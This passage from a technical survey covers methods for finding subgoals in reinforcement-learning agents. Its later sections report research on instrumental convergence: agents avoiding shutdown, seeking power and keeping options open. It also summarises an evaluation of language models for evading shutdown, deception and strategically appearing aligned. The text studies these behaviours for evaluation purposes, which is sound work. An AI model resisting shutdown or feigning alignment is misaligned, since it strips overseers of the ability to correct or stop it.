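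Finding the best division is again too hard for large graphs, so Evans and Şimşek use an approximation called the Louvain algorithm. Each state starts as its own region. The algorithm moves states into neighbouring regions as long as this raises the score, then shrinks each region to a single node and starts again on the smaller graph. Each round produces larger regions than the last and supplies one level of options. Options at a higher level use those from the level below.

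In a grid of rooms, the regions at the third of four levels matched the rooms exactly. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving between the largest regions meant moving the largest disc, and moving between regions at lower levels meant moving smaller discs. The number of levels grows slowly, and an office building with a thousand floors and about a million states needed only eight.

Evans and Şimşek compared the resulting agents with several others over 40 runs in six environments. The multi-level agent learned clearly faster in five of them. In the sixth, Towers of Hanoi, none of the agents with options did much better than an agent without options. In a two-floor office with 2,537 states, the multi-level agent learned much faster than the rest, and the agent with eigenoptions learned nothing.

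All these agents had options built from the complete graph, which a learner wouldn't normally have. In the room grid, agents that built the graph as they went learned only slightly more slowly than one given the full hierarchy. Someone studying a trained agent can use the hierarchy's levels to choose how much detail to report. For a thousand-floor office, a report could start with floors and leave desks until later.

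### What the methods cost

The size of graph each method can handle depends on how its running time grows with the number of states, n, and the number of edges, m. The last column assumes a million states with four moves from each, and leaves out constant factors.

| Method | What it needs | Growth in running time | Rough scale for a million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Cut | graph so far, source and target | n³ | 10¹⁸ |
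| Betweenness, equal move costs | complete graph | n × m | 4 × 10¹² |
| Louvain clustering | complete graph | about m, in practice | 4 × 10⁶ |
| L-Cut | the last h steps | h³ per local graph | 10⁸ with h = 500 |

Computing all the eigenvectors of a large graph is also slow, but Jinnai and colleagues point out that computing only the second is feasible even for very large graphs.

The amount of computation L-Cut needs doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but the method works only if the agent returns to the same states often enough to reveal the structure around them. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) tested a graph method based on L-Cut in a grid with one bottleneck and several agents. Each state in this task includes the positions of all the agents, so the number of states grows exponentially as agents are added. The method identified the bottleneck clearly with one agent and much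 less clearly with two, and it failed with three or more. For large state spaces, researchers have replaced the explicit graph with neural networks that approximate the eigenvectors.

### Scores that every agent shares

With equal weights, the betweenness table above is the same for an agent heading for the bottom-right corner, one heading for the top-left, and one moving at random. The calculation uses no information about the agent, so a high score can't be evidence about any particular agent's goal.

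The key shows how misleading betweenness can be. If someone unlocks the door, the planner from the first section ignores the key, but the key's betweenness rises from about 147 to about 327. The agent can now be in 18 cells without the key, and picking it up is still the only way to get from any of them to a state in which it holds the key. Even as a share of all ordered pairs of other states, the score rises from 23% to 26%. The formula counts paths to states such as standing in the second room with the key, whether or not any agent would want to be there.

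Behaviour derived only from the environment can also look purposeful. Machado and colleagues built eigenoptions for Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, using recorded moves and no information about the score. One option steered the chicken across well enough to score 28 points, close to the scores of the best game-playing systems of the time. The researchers had 1,024 options to look through, so it isn't surprising that a few resembled sensible play. But someone watching the 28-point option might easily conclude the agent was trying to score.

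Adding reward to the calculation only partly solves the problem, because the researcher supplies that reward. This is true of both the weights in betweenness and the newer versions of the Laplacian that Klissarov and colleagues describe as reward-aware. The scores show which states matter for the intended goal, so they will miss the agent's actual goal if training has given it a different one, as happened with the agents that Langosco and colleagues studied.

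The agent affects the scores only if it supplies the edges or their weights. It does so to some extent in Q-Cut and L-Cut, which both count the agent's moves. Klissarov and colleagues give a version of Q-Cut that replaces those counts with the probability of each move, summed over all available actions, which removes the influence of the agent's choices. Even in the original experiments, the counts largely reflected the layout of the rooms because the agents were still learning and exploring. Counts from a fully trained agent would be more informative. With the door unlocked, for example, the key-seeker's graph would include a visit to the key on every run, and the planner's would include none.

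## Finding the states that a trained policy steers through

To learn about a particular agent, an evaluator has to run the detector on that agent's own behaviour, then compare the result with what another policy would do on the same task. The comparison matters because the agent's runs include the states that the environment forces on it as well as those it steers through.

### Facts that every run of one policy shares

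In automated planning, a landmark is a fact that must become true in every possible run from the start to the goal. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) define a policy landmark as a fact that becomes true in every run of a particular policy. Every landmark of the task is also a policy landmark, but the reverse doesn't hold. In their example of a traveller catching a flight, being in a taxi is a landmark for a policy that always takes one, but not for the task, because there may be other ways to reach the airport.

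An evaluator could therefore list an agent's policy landmarks and cross out those that are also landmarks of the task. When the door on the 19-cell floor is unlocked, this removes the doorway from every agent's list but leaves "holding the key" on the key-seeker's list.

To compute policy landmarks, Sreedharan and colleagues build a simplified planning problem with one action for each state the policy can reach. Each action adds every fact that the policy's move might make true and removes none. A standard planning algorithm then finds the facts that must be true at some point in every plan, and the researchers prove that each of these facts is a policy landmark. The method requires a model of the environment and a policy that is certain to reach the goal eventually, though the policy need not be optimal.

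The definition isn't very informative for an agent that always behaves the same way. If the key-seeker makes the same ten moves on every run, all 11 states on its route are policy landmarks, including cells it crosses for no particular reason. Different starting positions or some randomness in the moves would shorten the list. But the definition is also strict, since a state doesn't count as a landmark if even one run in a thousand misses it.

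### Building a graph from the agent's own moves

Topin and Veloso (2019) build an abstract policy graph in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. They start with recorded moves, which may come from training, and discard any that the finished policy would not make, so that the graph leaves out the behavior of earlier versions of the agent.

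The method sorts the remaining moves by action, then splits each group on whichever yes-or-no feature makes the most difference to the agent's value estimates, stopping when no feature makes much difference. Topin and Veloso tested it on a manufacturing task in which making one item may require others. In one example, the graph contained a group of all the states where the agent had items 2 and 3, exactly the items that item 1 required, and always went on to make item 1. In a version with 32,768 states, the method needed samples from only a tenth of them to identify, with more than 93% accuracy, which features mattered.

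The graph doesn't identify subgoals, but an evaluator could run a bottleneck detector on it to look for them. Which states count as alike also depends on the agent's value function, and the CoinRun experiments showed that an agent's actions and value estimates can reflect different goals.

### Strategic states, step by step

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and select the states that a policy appears to head for. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), starts with the probability f(s, s′) that an agent following the policy will move from state s to state s′ in one step. The edge between the two states has the weight

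−log f(s, s′)

With natural logarithms, a move the agent makes 95% of the time has a weight of 0.05, and one it makes 5% of the time has a weight of 3.0. Adding these weights along a path is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is the most likely one, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find it.

The next step is to divide the states into clusters, called meta-states. For a state s and a meta-state Φ, the out-path count C(s, Φ) is the number of most likely paths that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s. SSX looks for the clusters that minimize

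Σ [(s − c)² − η C(s, Φ)]

where the sum covers every state, c is the centre of the state's cluster, and η sets how much the out-path count matters. The position of each state comes from eigenvectors, as in the spectral methods of the previous section, but here the matrix contains the agent's most likely paths. The first term groups states that the policy connects closely. The second pulls a state into a cluster if many of the cluster's exits go through it. The algorithm starts with random clusters and reassigns states until the total stops improving.

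SSX then chooses strategic states g₁, g₂ and so on within each meta-state, to maximize

Σ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σ max(γ(gᵢ, gⱼ), γ(gⱼ, gᵢ))

where γ is the likelihood of the most likely path from one state to another. The first sum favours states on many exits. The second, which covers each pair of chosen states, discourages picking two that lie close together on the same route. SSX picks states greedily, each time adding the one that raises the total most, and stops when the gain becomes small. Luss and colleagues prove that the gains diminish as the set grows, which is their reason for using a greedy search.

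Suppose an agent on the 19-cell floor crosses the doorway, continues along the middle row, and then turns down into the goal. If the first room is one meta-state, the cell just before the doorway lies on the paths from the room's 8 other cells to the 5 cells that the agent visits outside the room, so its out-path count is 8 × 5 = 40. If the meta-state also includes the doorway, the out-path count is 9 × 4 = 36 for the doorway and 8 × 4 = 32 for the cell before it. The cell that SSX flags therefore depends on where the clustering puts the boundary.

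Unlike betweenness, these counts depend on the agent's goal. If the goal were in the first room, no path the agent takes from that room would lead to the doorway, and both cells would score 0.

Like Q-Cut, SSX requires the evaluator to name the goal in advance. The goal is automatically the only strategic state in the meta-state that contains it.

### Four games and a user study

Luss and colleagues contrast strategic states with bottlenecks. They describe bottlenecks as independent of the policy, found from random walks, and meant for learning policies rather than explaining them. They tested SSX in four games.

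The first environment was an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms, where SSX had access to every state. The meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, SSX first picked the door leading to the goal. A method based only on the floor plan could also have found the doors, but not this order of priority.

The other games have too many states to list, so SSX considered only those within six or eight moves of a chosen position. In Door-Key, Luss and colleagues trained one policy with a locked door and another with an unlocked door. The first policy's strategic states involved finding and picking up the key, and the second's involved facing the door and going through it. This resembles the comparison between the key-seeker and the planner, but each policy ran in its own environment. Running the locked-door policy with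 the door unlocked would have better tested whether it still sought the key.

Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man, is a better test because both policies played on the same board. One earned its reward by eating food and the other by hunting the ghost. In the examples, the food policy's strategic states had Pac-Man eating food or avoiding the ghost, while the ghost-hunting policy's had it approaching the ghost after eating the pill that makes the ghost edible. The results were also fairly stable. When the researchers removed three random pieces of food from the starting board, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state moved by an average of 0.63 squares.

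In Pong, the fourth game, SSX had no access to the opponent's policy, so it estimated the likely paths by simulation. In one example of a strategic state, the agent's paddle was waiting near the bottom of the screen while the ball travelled away from the opponent towards the top wall.

In the user study, participants looked at explanations of the two Minipacman policies and answered whether each policy was eating, hunting, or "unclear". Each person answered ten questions based on SSX and ten based on a visual version of VIPER, which summarizes a policy as a decision tree. The researchers received 37 responses from people with quantitative or technical backgrounds and removed 5 as likely duplicates.

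Participants guessed correctly more often with SSX, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% for VIPER. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

The study measured how well people understood the explanations, not whether the agent valued the states in them. Participants knew the two possible aims in advance, and a picture of Pac-Man chasing an edible ghost suggests hunting whether or not that moment is a subgoal. The study had no control condition with ordinary frames from the same games, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing strategic states.

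*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for evaluators who don't know the possible aims. It builds a graph from observed states and actions alone, without access to the agent's network or reward. The evaluator proposes desires that the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a cooking task, and the method scores how strongly the agent appears to intend each one at any moment. If none of these desires explains the behaviour in some part of the graph, the evaluator can examine that part for ideas about which desires are missing.

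### Two doorways and a reference policy

Suppose someone blocks the doorway on the 19-cell floor and opens two others, one in the top row and one in the bottom row. The agent now starts at the middle of the left wall, and its goal is at the middle of the right wall. The route through either doorway takes eight moves, so an optimal agent with no preference would use each half the time. The trained agent uses the top doorway in 95% of runs.

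A detector that uses only the floor plan can't distinguish the two doorways, because the plan is symmetrical. In a graph of the agent's moves, the most likely path from the start to the goal goes through only the north doorway. But SSX would find the same path if the agent used that doorway 51% of the time, because it uses only the most likely path. Luss and colleagues mention weighting paths by their likelihood as an alternative.

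A simple way to keep the size of the preference is to measure the excess over a reference policy:

excess(s) = share of the agent's runs that visit s − share of the reference policy's runs that visit s

For the north doorway, the excess is 95% − 50%, or 45 percentage points. With 100 recorded runs, the standard error of the agent's share is about 2 points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

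The table applies the same formula to earlier examples. The reference policy chooses at random among the shortest routes to the goal.

| State | Agent | Agent's runs | Reference runs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North doorway of two | prefers north | 95% | 50% | +45 |
| South doorway of two | prefers north | 5% | 50% | −45 |
| Only doorway | any that reaches the goal | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Key, door locked | key-seeker | 100% | 100% | 0 |
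| Key, door unlocked | key-seeker | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Top-right corner of first room | walks along the top wall | 100% | 33% | +67 |

If an agent crosses an unavoidable doorway once on each run, the doorway has an excess of zero whatever the agent values. This measurement therefore can't detect a preference for standing in doorways, and a zero doesn't mean the agent lacks one.

A high excess doesn't prove that the agent values a state either. The top-right corner has a larger excess than the north doorway, yet it gives the agent no advantage, and a habit left over from training could explain both excesses. To find out why the agent prefers a state, the evaluator has to change the environment and observe how the agent responds.

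The result also depends on the choice of reference. The 33% in the table assumes that the reference takes each of the three shortest routes from the original starting corner to the doorway equally often, and one of those routes passes through the top-right corner of the room. If the reference instead chose randomly between equally good moves at each step, it would visit that corner on only 25% of runs, and the excess would rise to 75 points.

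Using a random policy as the reference changes the results much more. On the original floor, an agent moving at random gets through the doorway on only about 7% of eight-move runs, so any competent agent has an excess of about 93 points there. A random reference is useful for showing that an agent has learned something, but it makes forced states look like preferences.

When an agent uses several distinct routes, the evaluator can also analyse each one separately. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) groups recorded runs by strategy and looks for landmarks, the states that every run in a group passes through. In one of the paper's mazes, two players open doors for each other by standing on buttons, and the strategies differ in who collects a jewel and who stands on a button first. Each strategy has its own landmarks. In the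 two-doorway example, each doorway is a landmark of the runs that use it, even though neither is a landmark of the policy as a whole.

### Scores based on choice and information

Other researchers use four kinds of score to look for states where the choice of action matters. Only some of these scores depend on the trained agent's behaviour.

| Score | A state scores highly when | Behaviour that goes in |
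|---|---|---|
| Critical state | the agent strongly prefers a few actions | trained agent's action probabilities or value estimates |
| Decision state | the agent's action depends on its current goal | trained agent's actions across many goals |
| Free energy | pooling experience from nearby states stops or starts being useful | learning agent's value estimates and visits |
| Causal capacity | random moves lead to many different next states | random policy |

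*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines critical states in two ways. Under the first, a state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is low, which happens when the agent nearly always picks the same action there. The second uses Q-values, the agent's estimates of the return from each action, and counts a state as critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold.

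The entropy version works best for agents whose training also rewards them for acting randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues trained their agents this way because ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. For example, an agent that always follows the top wall would have zero entropy in every cell.

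The Q-value version avoids this problem, but it measures how much value a mistake loses, which may be small at a subgoal. Suppose that walking into a wall on the original 19-cell floor leaves the agent where it is. In the doorway, the best action has a Q-value of 0.73 and the average is 0.66, a gap of 0.07. Eight other cells have larger gaps, and the largest, 0.12, are in the two cells beside the goal. The doorway's gap is small because two of the four actions there bump into a wall and waste only one move.

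Luss and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a related score in Minipacman. The score picked out positions beside the pill or close to the ghost, where a wrong move would set the agent back. They point out that the agent isn't necessarily aiming for these positions.

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. In a Pong study with 72 participants, people trusted a policy much less after seeing it take the wrong action in a critical state. But their reported trust didn't fall significantly when the set of critical states left one out or included an unnecessary one. People who review a list of detected subgoals might also fail to notice that one is missing.

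Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, look for states where an agent's behaviour depends on its goal. They build on a 2011 paper by van Dijk and Polani, who first used this kind of information to find subgoals. The agent receives a different goal on each run, and its policy π(A | S, G) gives the probability of each action A in state S when the goal is G. Averaging over the goals gives a default policy π₀(A | S). The score for a state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

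D[π(A | S, G) ‖ π₀(A | S)]

Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze where the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at one end of the top. They argue that every state in the maze counts as a bottleneck, but only the junction is a decision state. Below the junction, the agent moves up whatever its goal is, so the score is 0. At the junction, it turns left for one goal and right for the other. If both goals are equally common, the default policy turns each way half the time and the score is 1 bit.

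The doorway's score on the 19-cell floor depends on which goals the evaluator includes. If the goals are spread evenly over both rooms, the agent moves left from the doorway for half of them and right for the rest, and the score is 1 bit. If they are all in the second room, the agent always moves right from the doorway, and the score is 0. A state can therefore be a necessary step towards every goal without being a decision state.

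During training, Goyal and colleagues also penalize the agent for using information about the goal, so it uses that information only when doing so brings enough extra reward. An evaluator could calculate the same score for an agent already trained without the penalty, as long as the agent accepts different goals. But that agent might take different routes to different goals for no reason, which would also affect the score.

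*Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third score. The agent has two sets of value estimates, one that treats each state separately and one that pools nearby states. At each step, it uses the set with the lower free energy, which here measures uncertainty. Pooling helps in the middle of a room, where the best action is usually the same in nearby cells. Around a doorway, the best action differs between cells on either side of a wall, so the pooled estimate becomes unreliable. The method counts how often the agent switches between the two sets on entering each state, then flags the states with the highest counts.

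In a two-room grid where a third of the moves failed, the method found the doorway by episode 40. By episode 50, it also flagged states along the best route to the goal. The score depends on the agent, but it partly reflects how much the agent has learned so far. For a room with a hallway, Mesbah and colleagues attribute some of the flagged states to early exploration. Someone with only the finished network would also have to collect new visit counts.

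Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, define causal capacity as the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random:

C(s) = H(S′ | S = s)

On the 19-cell floor, most cells score 2 bits, because the four actions lead to four equally likely outcomes. The doorway scores only 1.5 bits, the same as the corners of the rooms, because two actions leave the agent in place. In continuous environments, Yu and colleagues instead group the places within a set distance into clusters, so a crossroads scores higher than a point along a corridor. They report that the highest-scoring places in simulated mazes and houses matched the subgoals they expected. But a random policy generates all the data, so the scores would be the same for every trained agent in the same building.

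### When two models of a task disagree

The same kind of comparison can help a robot work out what a person wants. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't mention this because they think every route goes that way. A robot that knows about the metro might send them underground, and they would miss the city centre.

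Tulli and colleagues treat the bottlenecks in the person's model of the task as possible unstated subgoals. If the robot can't find a plan that includes all of them, it asks the person which ones matter. Choosing the questions strategically reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2 in mazes with 64 states, but made no difference in a four-room grid of the same size.

In a study with 54 participants, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one targeted question over a robot that asked about every possible location or action. This shows that people like being asked fewer questions, but not that the method correctly identifies what they want.

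The researchers find bottlenecks with a test that could also help an evaluator identify forced states. They first treat each possible outcome of an action as a separate action, which removes chance from the model. They then give a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for entering the state they are testing. If the best possible value from the start is positive, some route to the goal avoids that state. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 2 for the only doorway, an agent does best by staying in the first room and scoring 0, so the doorway is a bottleneck. With two doorways, the agent can use the one without the penalty and earn a positive return, so neither is a bottleneck.

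Trained agents can also act on a mistaken model of their task. An agent that has only trained with a locked door may fetch the key even after someone unlocks the door, because it has never learned that it can get through without the key. The key would then have an excess of 100 points, as it does for the key-seeker, even if the agent had never valued keys for their own sake.

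## States and conditions that are useful for almost any goal

An evaluator who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still guess some of its subgoals, because a few things help with almost any goal. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that looks for cancer drugs both need resources, and neither can do much once switched off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates for instrumental convergence: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, resources, information, improving one's own thinking and keeping options open. Tarsney suggests that most of these are forms of power.

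Bottlenecks overlap only partly with states that are useful for almost any goal. Both lie on the way to many goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes Q-Cut as a way to find "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". But some of the subgoals that most worry safety researchers are not bottlenecks, so the graph methods can miss them.

### Looking across many tasks

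Stolle and Precup's detector most closely matches the idea of instrumental convergence, because it picks as subgoals the states that an agent visits most often across many tasks. Bacon (2013), in *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery*, explains that each of the detector's options can start from any state that appears more often than average on the way to that option's subgoal.

Suppose an agent starts in the top-left corner of the 19-cell floor and receives each of the other 18 cells as its goal in turn, choosing at random among the shortest routes. It visits the doorway for 10 of the 18 goals, or 56%. When the door is locked, it visits the key's cell for 64% of the goals, including a few routes that cross that corner by chance. When the door is open, this falls to 8%. Unlike betweenness, which rose in the same case, the many-task count includes only journeys to assigned goals.

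The method's weakness is that its results depend on the list of tasks. If all the goals were in the first room, the doorway would score zero. A high count also doesn't prove that a state is necessary. Stolle and Precup's method picked subgoals even in an empty grid, where an agent could have walked around any of them, though the subgoals still helped the agent explore.

To use this on a trained agent, an evaluator needs either an agent that accepts different goals or several agents trained on different goals. The counts then work best as a baseline for comparison with one agent's runs.

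### Measuring what an agent could still do

Turner and colleagues approach convergence from the other side. Instead of asking which states agents visit, they ask how well an agent could do from each state if its goal were drawn at random. In their setting the agent receives a reward R(s) for every step it spends in state s, and the run never ends. V\*(s, γ) is the best possible return from s under that reward function. They define

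POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already stands, which it can't change. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. If the agent can choose from n states, and the discount factor is close enough to 1 that travel time hardly matters, the average is n/(n + 1).

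On the 19-cell floor with the door open, an agent that is allowed to stand still can settle in any of the 19 cells, wherever it starts. Every cell therefore has a POWER of about 19/20, or 0.95. The doorway, with a betweenness of 162, has the same POWER as a corner with a betweenness of 3.

This also holds outside the example. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The difference is small because an agent in the worse state can move to the other in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 0.01. Even the two far corners of the floor, eight moves apart, differ by at most 0.08.

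POWER changes sharply only when the agent takes a step it can't undo. The table uses a random reward for each position, whether or not the agent holds the key, and a discount close to 1.

| Situation | Positions the agent can still reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the floor, door open | 19 | 0.95 |
| First room, door locked, key not yet picked up | 19 | 0.95 |
| Holding the key | 19 | 0.95 |
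| First room, door locked, key destroyed | 9 | 0.90 |
| Second room, after the doorway seals behind the agent | 9 | 0.90 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0.50 |

Picking up the key doesn't raise POWER, because an agent that can fetch the key can already reach everything beyond the door. Destroying the key lowers POWER. A bottleneck detector, by contrast, would flag fetching the key but wouldn't be expected to flag keeping it safe.

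A state with higher POWER isn't always useful for more goals. Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one junction leads to three possible final states and another leads to only two of those three. The first has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet going to the second is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. For most goals, the extra final state isn't the best one, and keeping it available means taking a longer route.

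The definition also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. They offer a version that uses the best policy the agent can actually find. This is a more sensible measure for a trained agent, but an evaluator would have to find out what the agent can do when given other goals, and many trained agents don't accept other goals.

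### Conditions to keep, not places to reach

Staying switched on differs from a subgoal like reaching a door because the agent is already on at the start and only needs to remain on. In an ordinary run, the agent is on in every state and the off state never appears, so being on doesn't distinguish any visited state from the others. A detector that scores visited states therefore can't identify staying on as a subgoal, however hard the agent works at it.

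Several of the convergent subgoals have this form, including keeping one's goals unchanged. Turner and colleagues give two more examples. One is not breaking a vase in a room, because breaking it would permanently remove options. The other is staying alive in Pac-Man, which is optimal for most reward functions, even if they are nothing like the game's real score.

An evaluator can look for avoided states instead. Suppose that stepping on the top-right corner of the first room switches the agent off. A reference policy that ignores the switch and picks at random among the three shortest routes to the doorway would step on that corner in 33% of runs. If the trained agent never does, its excess there is −33 percentage points. Even 20 runs are enough to make luck unlikely, since a policy that ignored the switch would miss the corner in all of them only about 0.03% of the time. But an agent that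 always walks through the middle of the room out of habit would get the same score, so the evaluator would have to move the switch and check whether the agent avoids its new location.

Avoidance is most informative at traps, meaning states or groups of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that agents that maximize average reward tend not to stay forever in any particular state, though they may pass through it. For example, a robot may cross the centre of a room even if it has no reason to stay there. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters it cannot leave. An evaluator with a transition graph could therefore list the traps, then check which ones the agent avoids even when they lie on a short route.

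Another sign is a choice that keeps options open. Suppose that, on the floor with two doorways, going through the south one seals both. Both routes take eight moves, but the north route leaves the whole floor available while the south route leaves only the second room. If the run ends when the agent reaches the goal, an open doorway behind it is useless, and a preference for the north doorway might just be habit. Habit would be a weaker explanation if the agent took a longer route to keep the doorways open. Tarsney notes that an agent may give something up or take a risk to have a wider set of options, and an evaluator can measure what the agent gives up.

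### How far the theory predicts behaviour

All this would matter less if trained agents seldom acted to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, optimal agents would often avoid it. But trained agents aren't optimal, and training doesn't choose their goals at random, so the result may not apply to them.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) deal with part of this objection by considering only goals (reward functions) for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Suppose an agent trains only in the first room. Someone then moves it to the second room, seals the doorway and gives it the option of switching itself off. Training does not constrain how the agent values anything in that room.

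For any goal under which switching off is best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the nine cells gives a new goal that fits the training equally well. Under the new goal, the agent does better by staying on, because it can collect the cell's reward repeatedly but the reward for being off only once. There are nine such swaps, so for every compatible goal under which shutdown is best, there are at least nine others under which staying on is better. If there are n places that the agent can return to indefinitely, it does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 90% in this case.

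Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof needs. The agent has learned a goal, and that goal was drawn at random from those compatible with training. Rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, the environment is finite, and the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state seen in training. The proof depends most on the assumption that the goal was drawn at random. Nobody knows how training selects among compatible goals, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be equally likely.

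Tarsney drops the reinforcement-learning setting and considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. If one option makes available everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that option expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that is still running can usually get the effects of being off by doing nothing.

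Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that for such choices, no ranking of all situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two offers. It can rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first offer and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which offer confers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

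Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, which almost any goal would favour. It is a weaker guide in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Most test environments for subgoal detectors resemble neither case, but the result about rankings still applies to them. An evaluator can say that one route leaves strictly more options open than another, but should be wary of using any single number to rank routes that can't be compared this way.

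Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim still, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. He raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems for this:

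- The theorems are about avoiding shutdown. That helps to explain why a hostile system would be hard to stop, not why it would be hostile.
- The result depends on how the designer draws the map. Replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, and the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there and stay.
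- Counting permuted goals shows what an agent would do if its values were shuffled. The agent acts on the values it has, and good training may make the shuffled versions very unlikely.

The Dreamland objection is the most damaging one to the use of POWER as a detector. If the off state on the 19-cell floor became a sleep mode with 30 different screens, each with its own random reward, its POWER would be 30/31, or 0.97, which is higher than the POWER of the open floor, although nothing important has changed. Thorstad expects a sophisticated agent to see that the sleep states are much alike and value them similarly. That seems right, but the evaluator then has to decide which states count as different before calculating POWER, and the score partly reflects that decision.

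The objection about shuffled values is a reason to examine agents individually, so it is a weak objection to a method that does. If a particular agent avoids an off switch in its runs, that is evidence about that agent, whatever most reward functions would favour.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models are unlikely to develop badly mistaken goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. He also asked whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, and it explained why that would be a mistake. These answers are weak evidence about what the model would pursue, because a model that can explain a mistake in conversation might still make it when acting.

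### Starting from a list of suspected drives

An evaluator can also write down the subgoals that the theory predicts and test for each, instead of discovering them. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks that He, Li and colleagues published in 2025, does this for language models. Its six categories are evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model manages a five-day project and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model must report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour. The main metric is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

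In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used it to follow one model through training, testing 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then by reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marked its answers, for instance by running code against tests. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check.

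| Version of the model | Answers flagged, of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 69.7% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
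| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started. The rate then went up and down until step 200 and fell steadily afterwards. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing flagged answers and 3 started to. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two points in its training. They suggest that a checker for maths and code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. They also found that alarming wording in some of the tasks didn't explain the trend.

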